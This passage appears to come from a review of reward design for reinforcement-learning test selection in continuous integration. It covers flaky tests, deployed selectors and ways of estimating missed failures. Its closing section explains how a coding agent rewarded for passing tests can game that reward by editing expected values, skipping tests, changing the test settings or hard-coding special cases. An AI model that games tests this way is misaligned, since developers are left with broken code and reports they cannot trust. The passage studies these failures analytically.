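The network with the test case failure reward performed best on all three original logs. The table version did better with the time-ranked reward, though not as well as the network. The failure count reward helped neither version. That was poor learning rather than gaming, because this reward is the number of failures found, so a selector that finds few failures also receives a low reward.

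One sentence in the paper contradicts this account, saying that the winning combination's performance on Paint Control "steadily declines due to misleading feedback from the reward function". The sentence may name the wrong reward, because the original chart's caption describes this combination as the best on every log, and its performance on Paint Control trended upward when Lousada and Ribeiro reran the experiment. But the rerun did show a temporary decline. RETECS caught up with the simple rules after about 60 cycles, fell behind them over the next 90, and then caught up again.

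One simple rule was to run recently failed tests first, and the other was to add up RETECS's inputs, giving each equal weight. On IOF/ROL, RETECS took longer to match these rules, about 200 cycles in the rerun. On the Google log, it performed comparably to them almost from the start, partly because the rules did badly there. Past verdicts seem to predict failures less well in that log.

Spieker and colleagues also varied the time limit on Paint Control. With the same reward formula but less time, fewer tests return verdicts, so RETECS has less to learn from and improves more slowly.

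On the bank data, the network combined with the test case failure reward again performed best. Its NAPFD rose from about 0.2 to more than 0.6, and it took about 90 commits to match the simple rules. It never did significantly better than them, and Lousada and Ribeiro conclude that the extra complexity isn't justified unless performance improves.

The bank's high failure rate makes these scores hard to interpret. For a commit with the average failure rate and tests that all take equally long, a schedule made up entirely of failing tests would find 78 percent of the failures and score only 0.39, or 0.59 if the metric divides by the size of the whole suite. Scores above 0.6 must therefore come partly from commits with fewer failures or from failing tests that finish quickly. Random ordering gradually caught up with the other methods after commit 90. Lousada and Ribeiro suspect that the causes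 of failure had changed, but a rising failure rate would have the same effect, because order matters less when more tests fail.

### Rewards for past failures

On the Google log, the test case failure reward is zero for 399 runs out of 400. One response is to reward tests for earlier failures as well. Wang and colleagues describe a history-based reward by Yang and colleagues, who assumed that tests that had exposed faults before were likely to do so again. *Revisiting Machine Learning based Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration* (Zhao, Hao and Zhang, 2023) reports that Yang and colleagues compared three rewards on a network identical to the one in RETECS. They also proposed a time window, which speeds up the calculation by limiting how much history it uses.

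A minimal reward of this kind (an illustration, not Yang and colleagues' own formula) would be

r(t) = (number of failures in the test's last w runs, including this one) / w.

With w = 4, a single failure adds 0.25 to the reward in the run where it happens and in each of the next three runs. The total is still one point per failure, but the selector receives four positive rewards instead of one, so it has more to learn from. The window also stops a test that failed often last year from earning rewards long after its repair.

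However, three of those four rewards may go to runs that find nothing. They are also predictable, because RETECS receives the last four verdicts as inputs and these include three of the four results in the formula. A selector could earn most of this reward by running recently failed tests first, which is the simple rule that RETECS had trouble beating. It would find old failures quickly, but the reward would do little to make it look for new ones.

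Zhao and colleagues left this work out of their comparison because it differed from RETECS only in its rewards and its code was unpublished. Their decision made sense for a comparison of learning methods, but experiments that vary only the reward are the most directly relevant to reward design.

### The same rewards with a different learner

Prado Lima and Vergilio compared the test case failure reward with a version of the time-ranked reward on twelve systems, with time limits of 10, 50 and 80 percent. They tried both rewards on two learners, COLEMAN and the network version of RETECS. COLEMAN approaches test selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide the available plays between machines that have paid well and others that might. It treats each test as a machine and estimates the test's value from recent rewards, whereas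 RETECS learns from characteristics that many tests share.

Prado Lima and Vergilio conclude that the failure reward suits RETECS and the time-ranked reward suits COLEMAN. Their averages clearly support the second claim. COLEMAN had a higher average NAPFD with the time-ranked reward in 29 of the 36 combinations of system and time limit, and a lower one in three. RETECS had a higher average with the failure reward in 19 combinations and with the time-ranked reward in 16, and the two tied in one.

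The published averages make most of these differences look tiny, because they appear to score every cycle without failures as 1. The next table removes this effect for the 50 percent time limit by using a scale on which a selector that runs nothing gets 0 and the best possible schedule, calculated with full knowledge of the verdicts, gets 100.

| System | RETECS, failure | RETECS, time-ranked | COLEMAN, failure | COLEMAN, time-ranked |
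|---|---|---|---|---|
| Druid | 26 | 13 | 84 | 93 |
| Fastjson | 6 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Google log | 70 | 55 | 17 | 20 |
| LexisNexis | 18 | 26 | 59 | 62 |
| OkHttp | 60 | 39 | 81 | 87 |
| Paint Control | 97 | 86 | 97 | 97 |
| ZXing | 33 | 35 | 15 | 22 |
| Average of all twelve | 46 | 42 | 61 | 66 |

On the Google log, RETECS with the failure reward achieved 70 percent of the possible improvement over running nothing, and COLEMAN achieved less than a third as much. Their published averages are nearly equal, at 0.991 for RETECS and 0.989 for COLEMAN.

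Changing the reward moved the overall average by 4 or 5 points, while changing the learner moved it by 15 to 24. The better reward also depended on the learner, so a result for one selector may not hold for another. The low RETECS scores on LexisNexis are probably due to poor learning, since that log has only 54 cycles, fewer than RETECS needed to catch up with the simple rules on Paint Control.

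### Rewarding changed results at BMW

A later comparison, in *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (Schwendner, Knoche and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the three-test example at the start, in which a selector earned points by rerunning old failures. It uses 20 weeks of test results from BMW, which tests each change before merging it into the main code and runs longer or less reliable tests afterwards. The share of test runs that fail rises from 2 percent before merging to 58 percent afterwards, because broken tests no longer block anyone and can stay broken.

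In the later stage, only about 3 percent of test runs give a different result from the previous run. A reward for each failure would therefore pay for 58 runs in 100, although at most about 3 of them tell the developers anything new. Schwendner and colleagues avoided this by rewarding changes in either direction, since a test that starts passing again is also news. Their simpler reward, RNChange, is

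- 1 for a relevant change
- −1 for a flaky one, meaning that the result switches again within three cycles
- 0 for no change.

The second reward, CostChangeRank, replaces the 0 with a penalty proportional to the test's duration. The table shows the share of relevant changes that the selector found with each reward.

| Time limit | Random choice | RNChange | CostChangeRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.1% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
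| 60% | 59.0% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| 40% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 20.0% | 25.4% |

The duration penalty matters more when time is short, probably because several short tests fit into the time of one long one. With only 20 percent of the time, the selector trained on RNChange did no better than chance. (Schwendner and colleagues also report finding more than 87 percent of changes immediately at a limit of 50 percent. That doesn't fit between 51.6 and 80.6, so the two figures probably use different averages.)

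This stage did not include a selector trained on failures alone. The experiment therefore shows that such a selector would have had a strong incentive to keep rerunning broken tests, but not whether it would have done so.

The definition of a flaky change also covers some real faults. The log contains about 77 cycles a day, so three cycles take roughly an hour. If a developer repairs a real fault within that hour, the test switches back and the selector receives −1 for finding it. Schwendner and colleagues chose the three-cycle threshold with repair times in mind, and most changes that switched back did so within three cycles.

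For the tests before merging, they compared the test case failure reward with one they call CostRank. If x is the share of the scheduled running time that has passed when a test starts, CostRank is

1 − 0.9x if the test fails, and −(1 − 0.9x) if it passes.

A failing test earns 1 at the front of the schedule and close to 0.1 at the back, so the formula accounts for time as well as rank. But the penalty for a passing test also shrinks as time goes by, so the total reward is higher when long passing tests run first, which delays any failure that comes after them. For example, if a one-minute test and a nine-minute test both pass, the rewards are −1 and −0.91 with the short test first, and −1 and −0.19 with the long test first.

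The selector apparently didn't exploit this by running long passing tests first, which would have lengthened the wait for the first failure. With half the usual time available, that wait averaged 16 percent of the time limit with CostRank and 19 percent with the failure reward. The selector may have avoided the exploit partly because it receives a separate reward for each test, so it doesn't directly maximize the total for the schedule.

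A selector that could stop early would also get a higher expected reward by running almost no tests, because any test with less than a 50 percent chance of failing has a negative expected reward. BMW's scheduler prevents this by running tests from the top of the list until the time is used up.

NAPFD improved only from 0.70 to 0.71, which is small compared with the variation between the 1,766 cycles. The reduction in waiting time is more convincing. The choice of learner and of baseline again made a larger difference. With no time limit, the BMW selector scored 0.75, COLEMAN 0.72 and ROCKET, a fixed rule based on past failures, 0.58.

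### How learned selectors compare with simple rules

The failure rule at BMW did clearly worse, but it ignored how long tests take. In *Scalable and Accurate Test Case Prioritization in Continuous Integration Contexts*, Yaraghi, Bagherzadeh and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap on 25 open-source systems with test runs of at least five minutes. They scored only builds with failures. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averaged 0.82 on APFDc, the version of APFD that accounts for running time. Sorting tests by past failure rate averaged 0.71. Sorting by failure rate had the higher average on four systems, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

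The random forest's result is evidence for learning from past data, not for any particular reward, because the forest learns from labelled examples instead of by trial and error. It also had an advantage that has little to do with learning, since its inputs included test durations, which affect APFDc directly, while the rule used only failure rates. Yaraghi and colleagues tried 300 rules, but each sorted the tests by a single feature.

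In *Revisiting Test-Case Prioritization on Long-Running Test Suites*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried rules that combine two features. One kind of rule multiplies a test's priority score by its duration and runs the tests with the lowest products first. If the score is the number of builds since the last failure, a ten-minute test that failed two builds ago gets 20 and a one-minute test that failed ten builds ago gets 10, so the one-minute test runs first.

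Cheng and colleagues compared 59 methods on more than 57,000 test runs from ten large projects. The runs averaged 6.5 hours. Six of the methods were reinforcement learning selectors, which paired either a table or a network with each of the three RETECS rewards. Running fast tests that had recently failed gave the best results, ahead of all the more complex methods. Running the fastest tests first, without considering failures, did better than every other method that didn't combine features in this way. Without such a baseline, a comparison can show which of two rewards is better but not whether either is worth using.

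Zhao and colleagues examined how learned selectors cope with rare failures, though they also didn't include a simple sorting rule. They tested eleven selectors on eleven open-source projects and rescaled APFD so that, in every cycle with a failure, the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. A random order averages 0.5. The next table shows their average results separately for the five projects where more than 1 percent of tests fail and the six where fewer do. The last three rows are selectors from the Bagherzadeh study, and MART is the tree-based method that study used for comparison.

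| Selector | More failures | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
| MART | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| RETECS | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| COLEMAN | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Pointwise PPO2 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise ACER | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Listwise PPO1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

RETECS did about as well as a random order on both groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs more failures to learn from. To test this, they added synthetic failures to the training data using SMOTE, which creates new examples similar to existing ones. RETECS's average over all eleven projects barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.51, so scarce failures can't be the whole explanation.

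The reward may also be part of the explanation. This comparison had no time limit, and if every test runs, a failing test earns one point under the test case failure reward wherever it appears, and the failure count is the same in any order. Neither reward then gives a learner any way to tell better priorities from worse ones. The same rewards can work under a 50 percent time limit, because a test's priority then determines whether it runs.

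The pairwise ACER result is closer to evidence of gaming. As shown earlier, sorting tests by duration earns nearly the maximum under its reward when failures are rare, and would earn more than 99 percent of the maximum on the six projects with fewer failures. The trained selector scored below 0.5 on all six. On one project it scored only 0.03, which means it put failing tests almost as late as possible. A selector that sorted by duration would do the same if the failing tests were slow.

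Zhao and colleagues report neither the reward it earned nor how closely its order followed test durations, so it may have learned poorly. The six projects also contain only 41 failing cycles, some of which were used for training. On one project, all eleven scores are multiples of 1/7, as they would be if the result depended entirely on one failing test among eight. The listwise selector's score of 0.74 is another reason for caution, because its reward, as printed, gives it almost nothing to learn from.

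Adding synthetic failures raised the pairwise selector's average on these projects from 0.27 to 0.58. This fits both explanations, because more failing examples make failures easier to recognize and also reduce the share of the reward that a selector can get by sorting by duration. The pointwise selector's average fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34, although its reward also depends heavily on durations. Retraining the pairwise selector with a much smaller duration bonus and no synthetic failures would separate the two explanations better.

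Yaraghi and colleagues also found that their random forest used a test's age more often than any other input, and that failures dropped sharply after the first 10 to 20 percent of the builds in which a test ran. New tests often check code that is still under development. A reward could reflect this pattern with a temporary bonus for running new tests, which would also help tests with no recorded failures get their first runs. But the selector would receive the bonus whether the test passed or failed, so a batch of trivial new tests could use up the available time. The bonus would have to be small and expire quickly.

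### The limits of log replay

Replay makes these comparisons fair in one respect, because researchers evaluate every reward on the same verdicts and can count the failures each selector missed. But a replay can also give the selector information it wouldn't have in live use. Suppose the payment test fails in a cycle where the selector skipped it. If the program fills in the test's history from the log, the selector receives that failure as input in the next cycle and may rank the payment test higher. In live CI, the failure would have stayed unseen because the test didn't run. This kind of replay hides the loop in which a low-priority test is skipped, its failures go unseen, and its priority stays low. Researchers therefore need to check where each test's history comes from before concluding that a reward is safe.

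A log also contains results only for tests that the company chose to run. In IOF/ROL, the average cycle has results for about 95 of 2,086 tests. A selector trained on this log learns to order a list that the company has already shortened, and the log can't show whether any of the other tests would have failed.

The developers in the record could repair a fault whether or not the selector found it. In the BMW replay, the selector found every relevant change within ten cycles, but this result describes faults that developers could see from the first cycle, not faults the selector had hidden from them.

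Some rewards also depend on later results. In a replay, the program can look three cycles ahead to decide whether a change was flaky. In live use, the selector would have to wait for those cycles, and if the test didn't run in any of them, the selector still couldn't tell whether the change was flaky.

These limits affect training as well as evaluation. Pasupuleti and colleagues trained the AINTMA selector on 36 months of records, with about 4.2 million test runs, before deploying it. A selector trained on such complete records may depend on regular, recent verdicts, which it will stop getting for the tests it skips.

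Schwendner and colleagues used replay to avoid harming BMW's production system. BMW runs the same tests again after a change is approved and before it is merged, and the team kept this second run out of the selector's control so that it would catch any regression the selector had missed. In live use, such a run would also provide some of the missing verdicts for tests the selector had skipped.

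## Deployed test selection, flaky tests and the measurement of missed failures

Companies that use learned selectors in live CI usually still run all the tests later, as in the second run that BMW's researchers left outside their selector's control. The full run catches failures the selector missed and provides the results needed to count them. Most published figures therefore describe selectors that decide how soon a test runs, not whether it runs at all.

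### Selectors at four organisations

Facebook's predictive test selection system, described in 2019, learns from past test outcomes which tests are likely to fail on a given change. According to Plyusnin and colleagues, its inputs include each test's history, statistics about the changed files, and the distance between those files and the test in the dependency graph. The system halved the machine cost of testing changes while still reporting more than 95 percent of individual test failures and more than 99.9 percent of faulty changes to developers.

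The figure for changes is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to reveal it. If a selector caught each failure independently with 95 percent probability, it would miss one in 400 of the changes that break two tests. Real misses are probably not independent, since a selector that underrates one login test is likely to underrate other login tests too.

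Google's system predicts which tests are newly broken. Between full cycles, it runs the tests with the highest scores about every 20 minutes. On three months of production data, Kondareddy and colleagues found that running 25 percent of the tests in a full cycle caught 85 percent of the breaking changes. A random 25 percent caught 56 percent. The random figure is this high because running any one of the tests a change breaks is enough to catch it. If a change breaks three tests, a random quarter of the suite has a 58 percent chance of including at least one of them. The median time to detect a new breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37.

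The selector at T-Technologies ranks tests by their estimated chance of failing, and a developer can merge a commit if the selected tests pass. Plyusnin and colleagues write that their deployment runs up to 50 tests per commit, or 0.8 percent of the suite. At that setting, the selector caught only 26 percent of the failures, whereas the top 50 tests had caught an average of 47 percent in replay. The live system also drops tests from modules that seem unrelated to the change, which may explain part of the difference. The paper's abstract instead reports that the selector runs 15 percent of the tests and detects over 95 percent of the failures.

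Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, tried test selection in early 2023. *Enabling Experimental Regression Test Selection (RTS) on CQ Dry Runs* (Shrimpton, 2023) reports that the project's selection model needed about 65 percent of the testing resources to detect 95 percent of failures. The project planned to use the model for two weeks on a tenth of all changes, and only for the trial run that developers can request before submitting a change.

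| System | What the selector looks for | Share run | Failures caught | Faulty changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | tests likely to fail | about half the machine cost | over 95% | over 99.9% |
| Google | newly broken tests | 25% of affected tests | – | 85% |
| T-Technologies, setting in use | tests likely to fail | up to 0.8% of tests | 26% | – |
| T-Technologies, larger setting | tests likely to fail | 15% of tests | 95% | – |
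| Chromium trial | tests that matter for the changed files | about 65% of resources | 95% | – |

Google counts missed failures using its full cycles, which still run every affected test. When a test starts failing, an automatic "culprit finder" reruns it on earlier versions of the code until it finds the change that caused the failure. T-Technologies relies on its nightly runs, and Chromium ran the skipped tests when the developer submitted the change.

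The nightly runs at T-Technologies test a whole day's commits together, and Plyusnin and colleagues don't explain how they matched each nightly failure to the commit that caused it. Their results suggest that this matching needs care. The company's older method, based on coverage maps, ran 43 percent of the tests and caught 21 percent of the failures, whereas a random 43 percent of the tests would catch about 43 percent. Either selecting tests by coverage map was worse than selecting them at random, or many of the counted failures had little to do with the commit under test.

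### Predictors instead of reinforcement learners

Facebook, Google and T-Technologies all use supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict the right answer from past examples that engineers have labelled. AINTMA is the only deployed system discussed so far that learns from rewards. Plyusnin and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and gave it up because its predictions took too long. Jungwirth and colleagues chose supervised learning because it had beaten reinforcement learning in comparisons on open-source and industrial projects.

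A supervised selector learns from labels rather than from rewards for its own actions, so it can't find a loophole by trial and error, such as skipping a test to avoid a penalty. But labels can be as badly chosen as rewards. If engineers label a test as worth running whenever it fails, the selector learns to favour tests that always fail, much as it would under the test case failure reward.

Supervised training can also produce a degenerate model. In Google's data, tests that are not newly broken outnumber newly broken ones by about 40,000 to one. A model that always predicts "not broken" is therefore right 99.9975 percent of the time, and Kondareddy and colleagues warn that such a model can minimize the training loss. To prevent this, they discard most of the unbroken examples before training. Engineers at T-Technologies worried about the opposite problem, a model that predicts too many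 failures, and tuned their model's settings to maximize F1.

A simpler protection is to set the amount of testing outside the model, as Google, T-Technologies and BMW's scheduler do, so the model can't cause every test to be skipped. If Google's model gave every test the same score, Google would still run a quarter of them and would do about as well as random selection.

Missing verdicts can still affect supervised selectors if a team trains them only on tests that earlier versions selected. Google and T-Technologies avoid this by taking training labels from the full runs. If they dropped those runs to save more money, they would be training each new model on the tests that the previous one selected.

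### What flaky and broken tests earn

Suppose one test fails at random in 30 percent of its runs, and another is stable and catches a real fault in 1 percent of its runs. With a reward of one point per failure, running the flaky test yields 0.30 points on average and running the stable test yields 0.01. The flaky test yields thirty times as much reward, although developers learn nothing about their code from its random failures. A test that has been broken for months yields a full point every time, a hundred times as much as the stable test.

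Flaky tests are common. Micco reported in the slides *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google* that almost 16 percent of Google's 4.2 million tests were flaky to some degree, and that flaky tests caused 84 percent of the changes from pass to fail. Engineers removed flaky tests about as fast as new ones appeared. Jungwirth and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of 1,065 test failures over 50 months in the open-source program JabRef were flaky.

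Old failures add to the problem. In a month at Google, Leong and colleagues counted over 20 times as many failures as transitions (changes of verdict in either direction), and only 9.8 percent of the raw transitions were genuine. If both figures describe the same data, there was about one genuine transition for every 200 failures. A selector that earns a point per failure would then get nearly all its points from results that reflect no new change in the code.

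A common repair is to reward a test only when its result changes from pass to fail. Another is to reward it only when the failure repeats in reruns. According to Micco, Google reruns a newly failing test ten times and treats it as flaky if it passes even once. The table shows the average reward per run under each rule, assuming random failures are independent and developers fix each real fault before the next cycle.

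| One point for | Stable test, real fault in 1% of runs | Random failure in 30% | Random failure in 90% | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any failure | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 |
| a change from pass to fail | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| a failure that repeats in all ten reruns | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| a change from pass to fail that repeats in all ten reruns | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

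Rewarding changes in verdict deals with permanently broken tests but does little about flaky ones, because a test that fails at random also changes its verdict often. Reruns expose a test that fails 30 percent of the time, but they miss a broken test, which fails every rerun. They can also miss a test that fails 90 percent of the time, which has about a one in three chance of failing ten reruns in a row. With both rules, only the test that fails 90 percent of the time keeps an advantage, and its reward is three times the stable test's instead of ninety times.

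BMW's RNChange reward penalizes quick reversals and needs no reruns. Under this reward, the test that fails in 30 percent of its runs averages about −0.26 per run if it runs in every cycle, which discourages the selector from choosing it.

Fixed rules can also come to favour flaky tests. Elsner, Hauer and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating Readily Available Information for Regression Test Optimization in Continuous Integration*, compared methods on the records of 23 projects. With the best method for each project, a team could catch 90 percent of failures and save an average of 84 percent of testing time. Simple rules, such as skipping any test that hasn't failed in its last ten runs, often beat the learned models.

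This rule would need a supplement in live use, because a test that drops out never runs again. After a failure, the stable test with a 1 percent failure rate takes about 11 runs on average to reach ten passes in a row. The test that fails 30 percent of the time takes about 115, and the broken test never reaches ten. After a few months, the schedule would contain mostly flaky and broken tests and would still show many failures.

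### Measured effects on prioritization

Flaky results can make a test selection method look better or worse than it is. On Chrome, where about 99 percent of failures are flaky, they made methods based on past failures look better. *Contrasting Test Selection, Prioritization, and Batch Testing at Scale* (Fallahzadeh, Rigby and Adams) cites an earlier analysis of 276 million Chrome test results, which showed that flaky tests strongly affect these methods. Flaky failures repeat far more often than genuine ones, so a method that reruns recently failed tests finds many flaky failures and scores highly.

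At Google, Leong and colleagues saw the opposite effect. They tested a rule that favours tests with many recent verdict changes, counting the commits at which it skipped a test whose verdict changed. When the data included flaky results, 3.8 percent of commits appeared to change some test's verdict, compared with only 1.4 percent when flaky results were removed. Some of the misses counted against the rule in the raw data were therefore changes that had never happened. Even on the cleaned data, the rule did worse than two others that ignored verdicts, one favouring tests affected by many recent commits and the other favouring tests affected by many different authors.

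To measure the effect on training, Jungwirth and colleagues flipped a random 10 to 50 percent of the training labels on projects from BMW, Teamscale and GitLab. A selector trained on failures got significantly worse at every level on all three projects. They compared it with a selector that ignores verdicts and is trained on whether developers edited a test in the same commit as the code, on the theory that people who change a module also update its tests. With clean labels, the selector trained on failures was better, with average APFDs of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.98 against 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86. With more than 10 percent of the labels flipped, the selector trained on edits did better on BMW and Teamscale.

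Random flips only roughly imitate flakiness. They affect all tests equally, while real flakiness is concentrated in a minority of tests, which a filter could remove. They also turn real failures into passes with the same probability as passes into failures. Real flaky failures recur in the same tests, so a selector that receives failure rates as inputs can learn to predict them, which would raise its score on unfiltered data.

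On 25 GitLab commits, the selector trained on joint edits ranked the failing tests worse than a random order would. In every case, the tests were already failing on the main branch and had nothing to do with the change. Jungwirth and colleagues point out that finding such failures isn't a priority, but APFD counts them like any others. A selector that uses records of recent failures finds them easily, so part of its large lead on GitLab may come from detecting old failures. Without past failure rates among its inputs, its average APFD there fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

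Joint edits are also only a proxy for what the team wants. BMW's developers write acceptance tests for safety requirements once and then rarely change them. Adding these tests increased the failure-trained selector's lead. A label based on edits undervalues tests because they rarely change, which is a problem when they check safety requirements.

### The price of cleaner labels

According to Micco, Google spends between 2 and 16 percent of its computing resources on rerunning flaky tests. Immediate reruns also miss some flakiness. Kondareddy and colleagues describe a compiler that occasionally produces a bad file without reporting an error. The build system stores the file and reuses it in each rerun, so the test keeps failing although the code is fine. Google therefore waits a week before labeling its training examples, and by then later builds have often exposed the problem. If a reinforcement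 learner had to wait a week for each reward, the code base would have changed by the time it learned from the result.

Even with these checks, the labels are imperfect. Google checked by hand more than 250 changes that it had rolled back automatically, and found that the culprit finder had blamed the wrong change five times. Mistakes are more likely when a change breaks only a few tests, so Kondareddy and colleagues remove such changes from the training data. The remaining data contains mainly faults that many tests can detect, and the model is better at catching those. But a fault that breaks only one test is the easiest for selection to miss, because no other test will reveal it.

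At T-Technologies, reruns reduced the time saved by test selection. The company reruns each failing test several times, so a selector that is good at finding failing tests causes more reruns. Plyusnin and colleagues now exclude reruns and compilation from their measure of test time. This makes test runs easier to compare, but the measure omits the rerun time that a better selector adds.

The company also removes flaky and broken tests from both the training data and the selected tests. This is easy and removes any reward for running them, but if the only test of the payment page is flaky, the page goes untested until the nightly run. Leong and colleagues dropped every test with more than 14 transitions in a month. That removed 0.1 percent of the tests but 51 percent of the transitions that had survived earlier filters. About 4 percent of the removed transitions came from tests with no record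 of flakiness, and some of those may have been genuine.

Filtering out flaky failures can also hide a selector's mistakes. Jungwirth and colleagues suggest that when a test their selector considered irrelevant to a change fails, the failure is probably flaky. That is a good reason to rerun the test, but if a team automatically discarded all such failures, it would remove every failure the selector missed, and the measured share of failures caught would rise towards 100 percent.

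### Full runs as a source of missing verdicts

The most direct way to learn whether a skipped test would have failed is to run it later with all the others. Suppose a project the size of the one at T-Technologies, with 6,580 tests, receives 100 commits a day. Running 50 tests per commit takes 5,000 test runs a day, and running the full suite once a night adds 6,580. This more than doubles the total, to 11,580, but that is still under 2 percent of the 658,000 needed to run every test on every commit.

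The larger problem is that a failure the selector misses in the morning may go unnoticed until night, when any of 100 commits could have caused it. Finding the right commit by bisection takes about seven more runs of a reliable test, and more if the test is flaky. The delay also means that a reinforcement learner gets its reward for skipping a test a day after the decision.

Full test runs miss faults that appear and disappear between them. In their simulation, Leong and colleagues had to make assumptions about tests that had not run at every commit. If a test's last known verdict and its next one agree, they count skipping it as safe at every commit in between. If the verdicts differ, any of those commits may have caused the change, so they mark the test as "maybe unsafe" to skip at each one. A test that passes on Monday night and again on Tuesday night therefore counts as safe to skip all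 day Tuesday, even if a fault broke it at ten and a developer fixed it at three. Such a miss may not matter in practice, but leaving it out lowers the measured number of missed failures. A full run also cannot reveal faults that no existing test can detect.

Chromium's arrangement revealed missed failures earlier, because the skipped tests had to run before a change could land. It also let Chromium check the selector directly on each change, at least when the developer submitted the same code that went through the trial run. The skipped tests would never have run on changes that developers abandoned.

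Google has also considered predicting the results of skipped tests. Micco describes a service called Greenish, which estimates the probability that a project's skipped tests would pass, so that a team might see "98 percent" in place of a definite result. This helps a team decide whether to release, but it can't be used to check the selector, particularly if both learn from the same history and miss the same kinds of failure.

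Another option is batching, which means running all the tests less often on larger groups of changes. In simulations on data from Chrome, Google and the open-source project JMRI, Fallahzadeh and colleagues compared batching with a method that selects tests based on which ones tend to fail together. Selection shortened the median wait for results by up to 96 percent but missed up to 55 percent of the failures, while batching shortened it by up to 99 percent and missed none. The advantage depends on how many changes are waiting, because a single change cannot be batched. Batching can also hide a fault that one change introduces and another in the same batch fixes.

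### Random samples of skipped tests

A team that can't afford regular full runs can run a random sample of the skipped tests. Suppose a selector skips 100,000 test runs in a month, and the team runs 5 percent of them anyway, chosen at random. If 3 of those 5,000 fail, the estimated number of missed failures is

3 / 0.05 = 60.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the number of missed failures is wide, running from about 12 to about 175. If the tests the selector chose found 540 failures that month, it caught an estimated 90 percent of the total, but anything from 76 to 98 percent is compatible with the sample. The team couldn't tell whether its selector reaches the 95 percent that Facebook reports.

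A sample without failures would not prove much either. If the selector had missed 60 failures, a 5 percent sample would contain none of them about one time in 22. The team can improve the estimate by taking a larger sample or sampling for longer. With 60 missed failures, the typical error of the estimate is about 34 at a sampling rate of 5 percent and about 15 at 20 percent, so running four times as many extra tests cuts the error by a little more than half.

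The interval assumes that the failures are separate events. If one broken connection caused all three, the team has seen only one fault, and the true range is even wider. The three failures may also be flaky. Google found that 84 percent of new failures were flaky, and at that rate only about 10 of the estimated 60 would be genuine. Rerunning three tests takes very little compute, so the team should do that before multiplying by 20.

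Sampling individual tests is a poor way to count faulty changes. If a change breaks ten tests and the selector skips them all, a 5 percent sample has only a 40 percent chance of including at least one. The team could instead pick 5 percent of the changes and run every test on them to estimate the share of faulty changes that the selector catches. This requires about the same number of extra test runs, and the results also show which tests tend to fail together. But with few faulty changes in the sample, this estimate may be just as uncertain.

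### Weighting by the chance of selection

Most of the runs in a uniform sample are of tests that almost never fail. The team could run tests whose results are less certain more often, as long as it records the probability of choosing each test. Each observed failure is then counted as one divided by that probability, a method called inverse probability weighting. A failure in a test that had a 20 percent chance of running counts as 5 failures, and one in a test that had a 1 percent chance counts as 100. On average this gives the right total, because the extra weight makes up for the times those tests were not run.

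A team can use the same calculation to include missed failures in a reward. Suppose it considers a missed failure as bad as 20 wasted test runs and checks each skipped test with a probability of 5 percent. When a check finds a failure, the selector loses 20 / 0.05 = 400 points. On average, 19 out of 20 missed failures go unchecked and incur no penalty, so the average penalty is 20 points per missed failure, as the team intended. A live reward of this kind can distinguish a harmful omission from a harmless one, which none of the three RETECS rewards can do.

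Large, rare penalties make learning slow and erratic. A selector might skip the payment test during several faults without any penalty, then lose 400 points for skipping it once more. The weights can also become extreme. In the network version of RETECS, a low-ranked test may run only once in 740 cycles, when noise happens to select it, so a single failure of that test would count as 740 failures. Teams can cap the weights, but the estimate is then too low for the tests the selector runs least often.

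Weighting the logged results can't correct for tests that had no chance of running. A rule that always runs the top 50 tests and no others gives the rest a probability of zero, so its logs don't include what those tests would have found. At T-Technologies, only the nightly run fills this gap. The live system therefore has to choose some tests at random from the start, because nobody can add the missing probabilities to an old log.

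### What reaches publication

Most published accounts of deployed selectors come from the companies that built them, and a company has little reason to write about a selector that missed too many faults. The Chromium trial is a partial exception. In October 2025, a developer noticed that the project had removed the selector two years earlier and asked on the public mailing list what had replaced it. Shrimpton replied that the team had withdrawn it over concerns about long-term maintainability. Chromium no longer selected individual tests, and another team was experimenting with a new model. There might be no public explanation of the withdrawal if the developer hadn't asked, and no one in the thread said how many failures the old selector had missed during the trial.

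That reply also shows that a selector can fail for reasons unrelated to its predictions. It needs fresh data, retraining and someone to maintain it. T-Technologies retrains its model every two weeks because performance can drop when developers add new modules, although its experiments suggested that a model can last up to six months.

The deployments provide good evidence that a predictor can speed up feedback when the team fixes the number of tests and runs the full suite later. They provide much less evidence about selection without the later full run. At Google, a missed failure is usually found an hour or two later. Without full runs, the same selector could miss the fault indefinitely, and its training data would gradually lose the failures it needs to learn from.

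These deployments also provide little evidence about specification gaming in reinforcement learning, because so few of the published systems use reinforcement learning. A supervised selector that favours flaky tests has correctly learned a bad label, which resembles specification gaming but doesn't involve searching for behaviour that earns reward. The main exception is AINTMA, which does use reinforcement learning. It is also the only deployment for which the company reported how many defects escaped testing altogether. The figures for the others count failing tests or breaking changes that a later run detected, so they exclude faults that every test missed.

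## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

Unlike a test selector, which can only reorder tests or leave them out, a coding agent can often change what a test checks. The agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to write or repair software. Developers commonly train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passes a set of tests.

Suppose a payment test fails because the program rounds prices wrongly. A coding agent with access to the whole project can correct the rounding. It can also get rid of the failure without correcting the rounding, by changing the price the test expects, marking the test to be skipped, changing the settings that control which tests run, or adding a special case to the program for the price in the test.

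In its simplest form, the reward is

R(c, T) = 1 if the code c passes every test in the set T, and 0 otherwise.

A selector chooses which tests in T run while c is fixed, but a coding agent chooses c and, unless somebody protects the tests, T as well. Removing a test from T can never lower R, and if no tests are left, R is 1 for any code. Graders usually prevent that extreme by keeping their own list of tests that must pass.

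### What agents change

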